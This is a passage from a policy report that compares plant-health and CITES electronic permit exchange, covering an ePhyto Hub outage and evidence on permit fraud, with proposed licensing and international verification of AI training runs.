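The secretariat has not published the names of the affected countries, the exact dates or the number of delayed certificates. The Hub delivers about 8,900 certificates in an average 33 hours. Probably far fewer were affected in that time, since only some GeNS users lost access, but the later problems may have delayed more. There is no sign that anyone forged or altered a certificate during the outage.

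### How the outage compares with the targets

The Hub and GeNS each have an availability target of 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. A 33-hour outage in the first weeks of January uses three-quarters of this allowance, but the system could still meet the target if it failed for no more than about 11 further hours that year.

After any outage, UNICC should also restore the service within six hours and lose no more than one hour of data. The January outage lasted more than five times the six-hour limit. The secretariat did not report whether any data were lost.

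The six-hour limit is more useful to a border agency than the yearly target. An agency can wait out ten short interruptions, but one that lasts a day and a half can hold up perishable goods for too long. The yearly target also depends on how UNICC counts downtime. The secretariat described the outage as 33 hours of "reduced service", and the Hub continued to work for many users. If UNICC counts only the hours when the central system is down for everybody, the weeks of trouble in a few countries do not count. For one of those countries, two weeks without a connection would be 336 hours, more than seven times the yearly allowance.

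### How borders cleared goods

The published accounts do not describe how border agencies cleared goods during the outage. The agencies most likely relied on paper. Importing authorities could have accepted the printed copies that exporters still send with the goods, except where they insist on a signed original. Certificates that had already reached the Hub may have stayed there until importing authorities could collect them.

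The steering group's notes of its meeting on 3 February, about a month after the certificate expired, do not mention the outage. At that meeting the group discussed a drop in use in the Philippines, which it thought might be due to technical problems or unfamiliarity with the system. In May the American member reported that the United States was no longer receiving electronic certificates from the Netherlands, the Hub's second-largest user, and the European member offered to ask the Dutch authorities why. Nothing connects either case to the January outage, but the Dutch case shows that exchange between two of the largest users can stop without the group knowing the reason.

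### What the IPPC and UNICC changed

After the outage, the secretariat and UNICC agreed on four measures. UNICC must now tell the secretariat about all technical work at least two weeks in advance, except in emergencies, and countries must also receive notice. UNICC must override a change freeze if urgent work is needed to prevent an interruption, but it has to report and justify the decision and still follow the validation steps. The secretariat and UNICC also clarified which of them handles users' reports and incidents. Before any change that could affect connections, they will consider how national systems differ and give countries clear instructions.

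The rule on freezes deals with the immediate cause, and the attention to national systems should reduce the kind of trouble that lasted for weeks. Neither ensures that somebody notices an approaching expiry date. UNICC could have known the date from the day it received the certificate, and could have replaced the certificate before the freeze began. The four measures do not include an automatic warning or renewal, which would be a simple safeguard, although UNICC may have introduced one separately. UNICC missed the renewal even though its continuity plans were already being assessed regularly under the international standard ISO 22301.

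The measures also include no common rule, like the one in the CITES guidelines, for when border officers should go back to paper during an outage. The CPM noted the four measures in March 2026 and invited states to recommend others.

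## Does electronic exchange reduce permit fraud?

Electronic exchange makes it much harder to pass off a forged or altered certificate between two countries that both use it. It does little against traders who lie to get a genuine permit or who use a genuine permit for the wrong goods. Officials who work with ePhyto are convinced that it has cut fraud, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

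### Five kinds of permit fraud

A forged permit is one that the named authority never issued. An altered permit is a genuine one on which someone has changed the quantity, the species or another detail. A trader can also reuse a permit for a second shipment. In the remaining two kinds of fraud, the permit is genuine, unaltered and not previously used, but the trader either obtained it with false statements or a bribe, or presents it with goods other than those it describes.

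The table shows which kinds the two exchange systems can stop when both countries use them.

| Fraud | ePhyto Hub | CITES direct exchange, as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Forged permit | Yes, if officers rely on the electronic copy | Yes, if officers rely on the electronic copy |
| Altered permit | Yes, if officers rely on the electronic copy | Yes, if officers rely on the electronic copy |
| Reused permit | Only if the trader tries it in another country | Yes, if the importing authority can mark the permit as used |
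| Permit obtained by lies or bribery | No | No |
| Permit used for other goods | No | No |

Plant health officials told Pogorelsky that people had stolen or forged blank certificates under the paper system, for both exports and imports. With electronic exchange, the importing authority receives the certificate from the exporting authority's system. Even a perfectly forged paper certificate fails, because the officer will find no matching record. A forger would have to get a false record into the exporting authority's system, which is harder than copying a stamp.

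Altering a permit fails for a similar reason. If a trader changes 500 kg to 5,000 kg on a printed certificate, the electronic copy still shows 500 kg. But exporters still send printouts, and an officer who relies on the printout to clear the goods will miss the change, even if they have the electronic copy.

The Hub sends each certificate to one country, so a trader who presents the same certificate in a second connected country should be caught, because that country never received a copy. Within one country, the Hub does not show whether a certificate has already been used for another shipment. The importing authority's software has to match each certificate to a shipment and refuse any later shipment that uses it, even at a different port. CITES direct exchange goes further, because the issuing authority marks the permit as used.

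Neither system can verify that the information on a permit is true. Asking the issuing authority would not help, since it would confirm its own record. Good records can still expose some false claims. CITES reported in 2025 that Singapore's digital permit system uses stock cards to track imports and re-exports of listed specimens, so that quantities stay within the permitted limits. A company that legally imported 100 skins should be unable to get re-export permits for 150. This check uses Singapore's own records and does not depend on exchange with other countries.

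Somebody has to inspect the goods to find out whether they match the permit. Electronic exchange helps a little, because the data can arrive early enough for the authority to choose which shipments to open. Software that compares the permit with the customs declaration will not catch a smuggler who declares whatever the permit describes. Customs codes are also often too broad for this comparison. Sweden and Singapore told CITES that many codes cover both protected and unprotected species.

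### Genuine permits for illegal trade

Guinea's exports of great apes are a well-known example. Around 2010, permits from Guinea's CITES Management Authority covered the export of dozens of chimpanzees and several gorillas to China. Both are Appendix I species. The permits described the animals as captive-bred, but Guinea had no facility that bred great apes. In 2013, the CITES Standing Committee recommended that countries suspend commercial trade with Guinea in listed species. In 2015, Guinean police arrested a former head of the Management Authority on suspicion of fraud in issuing permits.

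If Guinea and China had exchanged permits electronically, the Chinese authority would have received the same false information sooner and with better proof of where it came from. The claim was suspicious even if the document was authentic, because gorillas do not live wild in Guinea and a breeding centre that could supply dozens of young chimpanzees would have been hard to overlook. Appendix I species also need an import permit, so officials in both countries had a chance to question the claim.

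Breeders in Indonesia could export wild-caught green pythons by deceiving honest officials, so the trade did not need corrupt ones. The biologists Jessica Lyons and Daniel Natusch surveyed wildlife traders in eastern Indonesia between 2009 and 2011 and recorded more than 4,000 illegally caught green pythons. They traced snakes from their capture sites to breeding farms in Jakarta, which sold them abroad as captive-bred. From the traders' monthly catches, they estimated that at least 80% of the green pythons Indonesia exported each year came from the wild. They suggested requiring breeders to present an eggshell for each snake, which would give officials physical evidence about the animal that an exchange of permit data cannot supply.

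Genuine certificates can also accompany infested plants. According to the European Commission's *Europhyt 2013 Annual Report*, EU members and Switzerland found harmful organisms in 2,483 consignments from outside the EU that year, five times as many as they stopped for illegible, fake or expired certificates. Many of the infested consignments presumably had valid certificates. Most of these cases were probably not fraud, since an honest inspector can easily overlook a few insect eggs in a load of mangoes. But the figures show that proving who issued a certificate solves only part of the problem.

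### What the 2023 evaluation found

The most detailed evidence on ePhyto and fraud comes from an independent evaluation in which Pogorelsky concluded that ePhyto had greatly reduced the number of fraudulent certificates among the countries using it. The evaluation ran from November 2022 to May 2023 and drew on more than 70 documents, interviews with more than 50 people, and three-day visits to Uganda and Samoa.

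The evaluation used contribution analysis, in which the evaluator sets out how a project is supposed to bring about a change, looks for evidence that each step happened, and considers what else could explain the result. Evaluators use this method when a project had no trial or comparison group, as here. Pogorelsky noted that it leads to a plausible conclusion rather than definitive proof.

The evaluation lists 53 people consulted. About 18 of them worked for national plant health agencies, and 12 of those were in Uganda or Samoa. The others were mostly exporters, donors, industry representatives and staff of international organisations, including the IPPC Secretariat and UNICC.

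All the agencies interviewed reported some fraud, and their staff named less fraud as a benefit of ePhyto more often than any other. Respondents estimated that attempted fraud had fallen by more than 75%. Pogorelsky did not report how many people gave this estimate or what they based it on, and gave no counts from before or after the change. A 75% fall could mean a drop from 40 cases a year to 10, or from four to one, which could easily be chance.

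An agency can count only the attempts it notices. If electronic records make altered certificates easier to spot, the number of detected cases may rise at first even while the actual number falls. Changes in estimates of "attempted fraud" therefore reflect both traders' behaviour and officers' ability to detect fraud.

Officials in Uganda said that fraud was frequent and easy under the paper system, and that ePhyto had closed off nearly all the ways of committing it. The evidence from Samoa is weaker. Inspectors there believed that ePhyto reduced fraud but could not name a case in which it had helped detect any. One inspector said that the "majority" of import certificates had been fraudulent under the old system, which would be an extraordinary rate. But the only electronic certificates Samoa was receiving at the time came from Australia, so ePhyto could hardly have solved the problem for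 imports from other countries.

Many of the respondents had introduced ePhyto or helped to pay for it, so they had a reason to praise it. But they also reported that it had saved little paper, and none could give a real example of it helping women in trade. Their view of fraud also fits how the system works. ePhyto has probably reduced forged and altered certificates between connected countries, but the 75% figure is the respondents' impression rather than a measurement.

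Other organisations have made the same claim with less support. In 2020, when about 45 countries were exchanging certificates, the final project report to the STDF already listed fewer fraudulent certificates among the results. The World Bank's article *ePhyto*, written before the system was fully running, presented lower fraud risk as a benefit but offered no data. The Bank was helping countries introduce the system.

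Pogorelsky suggested that the STDF consider studying certificate fraud and how ePhyto affects it, partly because such a study might interest regulators of animal health and food safety, who had been slower to adopt electronic certificates. The suggestion was part of a recommendation to be carried out within two to five years, a period that ends in May 2028. No such study appears to have been published yet. The larger ePhyto studies since then have dealt with exporters' savings and carbon emissions.

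### What border records show

Some border agencies record fake certificates as a separate category. Defra's *Interception of commodities due to non-compliance other than presence of harmful organism* (2022) lists 1,338 cases of non-compliance in the United Kingdom between January and October 2022. The totals for each reason, across all exporting countries, were as follows.

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
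| No certificate | 1,142 |
| Additional declaration missing or inadequate | 76 |
| Prohibited goods | 66 |
| Incomplete certificate | 22 |
| Wrong identity declared, including two cases of prohibited goods | 14 |
| Expired certificate | 10 |
| False information | 3 |
| Copy without endorsement | 3 |
| Altered document | 1 |
| Fake or forged document | 1 |

In 85% of cases there was no certificate at all. Seeds from the United States made up 332 of the 1,142, and many of these were probably small parcels sent by people who did not know the rules. Electronic exchange can do little about goods for which nobody requested a certificate.

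Forgery, alteration and false information together account for five cases, or 0.4%. Some of the 14 cases of wrong identity may also have been fraud, but the table does not separate fraud from accidental mislabelling. Inspectors released three of these consignments, so they probably did not regard those three as serious.

The forged document came with plants from Italy. Defra (2022) also recorded a forged document, probably the same one, in its list for the week from 26 May. That document came with windmill palms carrying *Paysandisia archon*, a moth whose caterpillars bore into palm trunks. A forged certificate can therefore let in the kind of pest that certification is meant to keep out.

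Inspectors record only the forgeries they recognise, so the low number does not show that forgery is rare. The table also omits the number of consignments they checked, which is needed to calculate a rate of fraud. It covers only one period, so it can't show whether ePhyto changed anything.

The EU's older records cover several years but combine fake certificates with illegible and expired ones. EU members and Switzerland stopped the following numbers of consignments from outside the EU for these reasons:

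| Year | Illegible, fake or expired certificate | Additional declaration missing, inadequate or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 772 | 400 |
| 2010 | 992 | 293 |
| 2011 | 528 | 249 |
| 2012 | 466 | 761 |
| 2013 | 498 | 566 |

Cases in the first group fell by more than half between 2010 and 2012, five years before countries began to test the Hub. The same drop after 2018 would have looked like strong evidence for ePhyto. These numbers also depend heavily on inspectors' effort. Cases in the second group tripled in 2012 because, as the European Commission explained, some members had started to check additional declarations meticulously.

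For wildlife, the CITES Secretariat warns governments about particular stolen or forged permits. These warnings help officers recognise those permits, but they do not show how many false permits are in use.

A better study would take a random sample of paper certificates and ask the issuing authorities to confirm each one. It would repeat the check after the countries connect, and run both rounds in countries that stay on paper, in case fraud is changing everywhere. The number of certificates needed depends on how common fraud is. If one certificate in 1,000 is false and ePhyto cuts this to one in 4,000, researchers would need about 17,000 certificates from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If half of all certificates were false, as the Samoan inspector's remark implies, a few dozen would be enough. A small study in a country where officials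 report frequent fraud would therefore be cheap and quite informative.

### Is forgery impossible between connected states?

Exchanging ePhytos largely prevents outsiders from using forged paper certificates, provided that the importing country insists on the electronic copy. Pogorelsky wrote that forging certificates is "no longer possible" where countries exchange ePhytos, because a forger has no way to get them onto the Hub. That is wrong as a general statement, since the same evaluation reported that someone could still steal and use an agency's login details. It also reported that no agency believed the system had eliminated all fraud.

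The Hub identifies only the sending computer system, so a dishonest official, or someone using an honest official's login, can create a certificate that looks like any other. A digital signature does not solve this if that person can also use the signing key.

A stolen login could do more damage than stolen paper forms. A thief with 50 blank forms can produce only 50 certificates, but one with a login can keep issuing them until someone notices. However, a well-designed system records which account issued each certificate and when. The exporting authority can compare these records with its inspections and fee payments, and investigate any certificate that has neither. The importing authority can't do this, because it sees only the finished certificate.

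The people Pogorelsky interviewed reported no false notifications of incoming ePhytos, which is some evidence that outsiders had not broken into the exchange. It is weaker evidence that insiders were not committing fraud, because a certificate that an official issued for a bribe would arrive in the normal way.

### How the paper route weakens the protection

A forger can avoid the exchange if the importing country still accepts paper. Suppose a country receives 100 forged certificates a year, spread evenly across its trade, and then moves 90% of that trade to electronic certificates. Ten forgeries remain if the forgers do not adapt, and up to 100 if they all switch to the trade that still uses paper. The real number would probably be in between, since not every trader can plausibly claim that the goods come from a country that still issues paper.

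Officers can reduce this risk if they know which countries issue all their certificates electronically. A paper certificate from such a country should have an electronic record, so an officer who can't find one has good reason to stop the goods. If the country still issues some certificates only on paper, a missing record is very weak evidence of fraud. A country therefore gains much more protection from moving its last few certificates to the electronic system than from moving the same number earlier.

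Much trade still takes place outside the system. STDF (2024) published an estimate that ePhytos covered about 17% of plant exports by value in 2023. Only 30–35% of agrifood exports need a phytosanitary certificate, so the other 83% did not all travel with paper ones. In the EU's TRACES system, about 65% of the 5.4 million official documents in 2024 were electronic, according to REHIS's *EU publishes annual report on food trade platform*. About 1.9 million were not, though these figures also include documents for animals and food.

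Paper is used much more widely for CITES permits. In the 2023 UN survey, 33 of the 163 participating countries had a partial electronic CITES system and 14 were planning one. Even countries with electronic permits normally issue paper ones too, so someone who forges a CITES permit faces much the same checks as before.

If two countries refuse paper permits from each other, even a well-made paper forgery can't be used in trade between them. Argentina and Chile had stopped accepting each other's paper phytosanitary certificates by 2020, according to the STDF project report.

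Even with electronic exchange, an emergency can give forged permits a way through. During the pandemic, several countries accepted PDFs, faxes and emailed copies, which arrived "with no certainty as to their validity". In an outage, border officers likewise have to accept weaker proof or let fresh goods spoil. They could record every certificate they accept this way and compare it with the electronic record once the system is running again. This would be too late to stop the flowers or fruit, but the authority would learn which traders had used a forgery.

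## How AI training licences would differ from trade permits

A cloud operator checking an AI training licence would ask the same four questions as a port officer, but under very different conditions. Such licences also do not exist yet. The controls that governments have begun to introduce mostly cover the release of finished models.

### What the US government controls in late 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), developers would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Legal analysts at Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory support.

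Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI developer Anthropic, which had to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June its competitor OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but the order of events supports its description, since OpenAI waited for approval two weeks after the government's controls had forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

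The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A cloud operator in another country could do little with an approval under the framework, because it could not find out what the approval means.

An authority deciding whether to allow a model's release can test the finished model, but one deciding whether to allow training has to judge a model that does not exist yet, based on the planned size of the run, the data and the developer's security. The size of the run is the easiest of these to measure in advance, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can plan a run to stay just under a limit, better algorithms can produce a more capable model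 with the same computation, and cheap further training can change what a finished model can do.

A government can stop a training run halfway or, as the June controls showed, withdraw a model that the developer runs on its own servers. It can't do much once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone can then copy them. Khawam (2026) makes the same point about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

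Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved from calling for government control of AI releases towards calling for control of training. In June 2026 he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. Under the passage on testing, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block "internal frontier training" as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

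The scheme as described would give the government a veto rather than require a licence. The developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model, and the government could step in. A CITES exporter, by contrast, may not ship until the permit has arrived. This difference matters to a checker, who can examine a licence but would have to ask the government to confirm that it had not vetoed the training.

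The proposal also places its duties on developers and almost none on cloud operators. The exception is a call to block China's remote access to data centres, which would depend on the customer's identity rather than a permit. Amodei runs Anthropic, which the law would bind along with its competitors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

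### Proposals for international licensing

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for licensing across borders. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license developers, large training projects and data centres in their own territory, and the organisation would assess whether each country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. Certified countries could refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries or to import products that rely on AI from them.

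A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. This resembles the IPPC's shared GeNS application, except that the organisation would supply inspectors as well as software.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty with a different aim, which is to stop countries from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The draft treaty would ban the largest training runs everywhere, and a coalition led by the United States and China would approve and monitor medium-sized ones.

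Both plans measure a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it uses. Scher and colleagues count chips in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that need permission | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, as an example | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP; larger runs banned |
| Who grants it | The national regulator | The coalition's authorities |
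| Data centres covered | More than 1,000 data-centre chips, as an example | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s |
| What operators must do | Refuse unlicensed developers and projects; account for chips bought; protect models from theft; report frontier training | Keep the chips in monitored facilities and give inspectors physical access |

An H100 working at about half its top speed performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so sixteen would need two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed under the chip limit of Scher and colleagues could therefore hardly carry out a banned run in secret. Under the example figures of Trager and colleagues, a data centre with 900 H100s would need no licence but could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in less than four weeks. The developer would still need permission, but nobody at the data centre would have to check it.

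Trager and colleagues come closest to addressing how a cloud operator would decide whether to accept a foreign licence. They would forbid operators to serve unlicensed developers, but they do not explain how an operator in Norway, for example, would check whether a Canadian licence was genuine. The question hardly arises in Scher and colleagues' plan, because the coalition both approves the training runs and sends the inspectors.

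Other proposals rely on the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits on computation with registers of chips and a form of licensing built into the chips. These proposals depend on tools such as on-chip meters and mathematical proofs that a run followed the rules, which the review concludes are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty in which the parties verify one another's compliance.

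The more recent papers on verification consider that the state itself might cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on violations that well-funded governments try to hide. It proposes that verification should make cheating much harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A one-month run would then take over eight years. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running their existing models, but it also restricts research, which a permit for a training run would not cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to verify those restrictions.

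None of these proposals appears to use ePhyto or CITES as a model. Trager and colleagues draw on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime, and others draw on nuclear treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which covers the aims of such agreements and how states might leave them, cites arms control treaties and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

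China's rule on foreign pilots' licences is close to a permit check. China accepts a licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. But a pilot's licence certifies a person for many flights, so it is a better model for licensing a developer than for licensing one training run, which is more like a consignment of plants.

### The checker may be a company

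A cloud operator that turns away a developer loses a customer who might have rented thousands of chips for months, whereas a port officer works for the state and loses nothing by turning away a shipment. Trager and colleagues would counter the temptation to serve unlicensed developers with penalties and the possible loss of the operator's own licence, which should work as long as the regulator is likely to detect violations.

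The operator may also be a competitor. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and build large models themselves, so a developer might have to show its plans to a rival. The rival could also use a doubt about the licence as an excuse for delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic recently postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CITES authorities may take up to 30 days to answer a question about a suspicious permit, and a wait that long would seriously harm a developer's competitive position.

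A developer that trains in its own data centre is also its operator. If the rules tell the operator to check the licence, the company is checking itself, so the regulator has to check the licence instead.

The ePhyto Hub and CITES direct exchange connect only government authorities, so they offer little experience with private companies checking permits. An AI exchange could also send licences only to governments. The regulator in the data centre operator's country would receive the licence and tell the operator whether to go ahead. The operator would not have to judge a foreign document, but every country with large data centres would need a regulator able to do so.

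### The run lasts for months

Withdrawing an AI training licence can still be useful after the run has started, because the run stays where it is, whereas withdrawing a plant trade permit is of little use once the goods have left the port. Suppose a developer has a licence for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 H100s, which takes almost four months at the speed used above. If the issuing authority withdraws the licence in the second month, the operator can still stop the run.

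A message that arrives a few hours late would therefore hardly matter. But the operator can't rely on a single check at the start, because in the following months the authority may withdraw the licence or tighten a condition, and the developer may want to continue beyond the permitted size.

The CITES rule that each permit covers one consignment also suits AI training badly. Large training runs often stop because of faults and resume from a saved copy, and a developer may move a run to another data centre. If the first data centre's operator marked the licence as "used" when the run began, the second operator would have to refuse it. Checkers need to track how much of the permitted computation the developer has consumed. The closest equivalent in the trade systems is the CITES message for reporting how much of a shipment arrived.

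It is also unclear when a training run ends, because developers go on adjusting a model after the main computation. This later training can add abilities with little extra computation. The contents of a crate of orchids are fixed by the time an officer opens it, but a licensed model could change after every check. An authority would have to decide whether the original licence covers the later training, or when the developer needs another.

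### Licences would be few, valuable and partly secret

The number of licences would depend heavily on the compute threshold. If only the largest runs needed one, perhaps ten developers would each apply a few times a year. A run of 10²² FLOP takes one H100 about 5,600 hours, which would cost around USD 11,000 if the chip rented for USD 2 an hour. Many universities and small companies could afford that, so if the threshold were 10²² FLOP, the coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues might have to approve thousands of runs a year.

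With only a few dozen AI licences a year, there would be much less need for an automatic exchange. The Hub delivers about 2.35 million certificates a year, too many to confirm by telephone. Officials could confirm every AI licence personally, and the effort would be worthwhile because one forged licence could allow a training run costing many millions of dollars. Reliable proof would matter much more than speed and labour savings, the main benefits that exporters get from ePhyto.

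There would also be too few licences to measure whether the exchange reduced fraud, because detecting a change could require thousands and there might be only thirty.

Data on the plant trade are confidential too, but AI developers have more to protect. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a developer would tell its regulator in advance about its training procedure, data and hardware. They worry that an international body could pick up technical secrets from this information, as some states are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. They therefore leave the oversight of companies to the home country.

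The licence sent abroad could leave out most of this, but the record that it was sent would still be revealing. An entry in the Hub's log showing that Kenya sent the Netherlands a certificate reveals nothing, because so many certificates are exchanged. If the American authority sent only three licences abroad in a year, a competitor or foreign intelligence service would learn from an entry showing that one went to Norway that a large run was about to start there. Limiting the Hub to reading the header would therefore not protect this information well enough.

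Leaving out details also weakens the check, because an operator that knows only that a licence exists cannot tell whether the job on its machines is the one the authority approved.

### What an operator can see of a workload

Customs officers open few crates, but they can open one if they have doubts and have a biologist identify the species. An operator usually can't inspect a customer's computation this way. Customers expect privacy and may encrypt their data, and staff could learn little from the raw numbers even if they saw them.

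An operator has very good information on quantity because it bills for the chips and the hours. From these it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation that the customer cannot dispute. For example, a thousand H100s, each performing at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, cannot reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days. The operator is therefore better placed to check quantity than a port officer who has to estimate the number of watch straps in a container.

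The limit fails if a developer divides one training run among several operators, because each sees only its own part, which is below the threshold. Trager and colleagues want operators to report frontier training partly so that a regulator can combine the parts. If the operators are in different countries, their regulators would have to share the reports, but neither ePhyto nor CITES direct exchange adds up what several importing countries have received under one permit.

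It is harder to establish what kind of work chips are doing than how much. A large group of chips can train a new model or answer questions for users of an existing one, and only training would need a licence. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose starts by telling these two uses apart. They would like tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do this, but these still have to be developed, so inspectors would start with constant physical access. Until better tools exist, an operator would mostly have to trust what the customer declared, much as an officer cannot tell by looking at a parrot whether it was bred in captivity or caught in the wild.

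### The issuing state may want its developer to win

Exporting countries also have an interest in certifying their own farmers' goods, but the importing country can detect bad certificates. If inspectors keep finding insects in certified mangoes, the importer has reason to doubt the authority that issued the certificates and can refuse the next shipment. A licence for an unsafe training run may produce no such evidence until the damage is done, and foreigners may never see any.

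A government probably also has a stronger incentive to misuse AI training licences than trade permits, because it may regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and one large licence matters more to it than a permit for one load of fruit. It may also use licences against a company it dislikes. In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Conner warned that the president could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner does not claim that this has happened. A foreign operator who received a genuine American licence, or was told that there was none, could not tell whether the decision was based on safety.

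Guinea's permits for "captive-bred" apes posed the same problem, and CITES responded by judging the country as a whole and recommending a suspension of trade. The plan by Trager and colleagues centres on this kind of judgement. Any exchange of licences therefore needs the plan alongside it, because an exchange can only confirm that a state has made a decision.

The verification papers assume even less trust between states. If a government may be secretly running a forbidden project, a licence signed by that government proves nothing. Permit exchange can help states that accept each other's decisions stop private actors from cheating, but it is of very little use when the states suspect each other.

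### A domestic run has no importing country

These differences make a permit exchange harder to build, but a more basic objection is that there may be nobody to receive the permit. Plant health certificates work because the importing country has a reason to check them and the goods have to pass through a place it controls. Foreign pests threaten its farms and forests, so it pays officers to check the certificates and turns away goods without one.

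A developer that trains a model in its own country does not have to pass a foreign border check. The electricity, chips and staff are all in that country, and the same government grants the licence and supervises the data centre. Other countries may well be in danger from the result, since a model can cause harm far from where it was trained, but they control no checkpoint that the training run must pass.

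CITES partly resembles AI training licensing in that a false wildlife permit mostly does its harm outside the importing country. But wildlife shipments still cross a border, where the importing country can check them. The other models that Trager and colleagues use also involve border crossings, since aircraft land at foreign airports and ships enter foreign harbours. After a Russian airliner that had left Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in 2015, the United Kingdom was able to stop flights to and from the airport because its own passengers were flying there.

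Domestic rules may come first, which would make the gap more noticeable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start by controlling the pace of US development and extend this to other countries later. Until then, no foreign authority would read the licences.

When a developer rents computing power abroad, the foreign operator can refuse access until it sees a licence. This is the case that most resembles the plant trade. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train certain large models, but President Trump revoked the order.

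The reply covers only runs that cross a border, and a developer refused by a foreign operator can try a third country or train at home. Still, the number of developers who train abroad today understates its value. If one country introduced strict licensing, its developers would have a new reason to move their runs elsewhere, and checks by foreign operators would block that move. However, the host country has less reason to check than a country that fears a plant pest, because it earns money from the data centre and the model is no more dangerous there than anywhere else.

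AI chips are traded across borders even when training runs stay within one country. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so the countries that control the supply can set conditions on sales. The proposals by Trager and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues both use export controls in this way. The exporting country would do the checking, whereas in the plant trade the importing country does. It could require a foreign data centre to accept only licensed runs.

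A country sells a chip once, and the buyer then uses it for years and for many different training runs. The seller can refuse the next delivery if it learns of a violation, but it cannot check the licence for each run when the run takes place. The proposal by Scher and colleagues also requires finding the chips that data centres already own, with the help of intelligence agencies, power consumption records and whistleblowers. Export controls do not restrain a country that makes its own chips or controls their supply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports in answer to worries about China. The bills are meant to hold back a competitor, and a foreign government could not use them to check an American training run.

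A border check becomes possible again when the developer wants to sell the finished model abroad. An importing country could refuse any model without a training licence from an approved authority, and the plan of Trager and colleagues relies heavily on this. The importing country has a motive to check because it is protecting its own users, and the check covers models that developers trained at home. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects. Losing access to a large market would be a serious penalty for a company that has spent heavily on training.

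An import check comes after the training run, however, so refusing to import a model does not help if somebody steals it or the developer loses control of it during training or internal use. A government that wants a model for its own purposes may not care about foreign sales. Published weights can enter a country as an ordinary download. A model also carries no visible sign of the run that produced it, so an importing authority would need some way to match the model to the licence. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

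Of these answers, only treaty inspection would put foreign checkers inside a domestic data centre before or during the training run. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would work in monitored facilities in every participating country, including the United States and China. The evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies would have similar access, but they would work under domestic law, and other governments would have no right to their findings.

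An inspector who can examine the chips needs the licence mainly to see what the authorities have approved. Exchanging permits is then a minor part of a much larger system, which requires rival states to admit each other's inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

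## What an exchange for AI licences would require

States that accept one another's AI licences would still need a way to send them to one another. Several organisations have looked into using the ePhyto Hub for other certificates, mainly those for meat and live animals, but it doesn't seem to carry any of these regularly.

### Attempts to reuse the Hub

Australia and New Zealand sent a single meat certificate through the Hub as a test, according to Pogorelsky. The test showed no technical barrier, and UNICC saw no technical barrier to adding a veterinary module to GeNS.

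Australia and New Zealand were about the easiest pair to choose. New Zealand stopped issuing most paper plant and food certificates for Australia in August 2020, according to the *eCert New Zealand help card* from Australia's Department of Agriculture. It kept paper for live animals, reproductive material, and goods in luggage or the mail. The Department also lists Australia's meat exports to New Zealand as paperless. Both countries therefore had software that could produce and read each other's meat certificates, and the test provides very little evidence about countries without such an arrangement.

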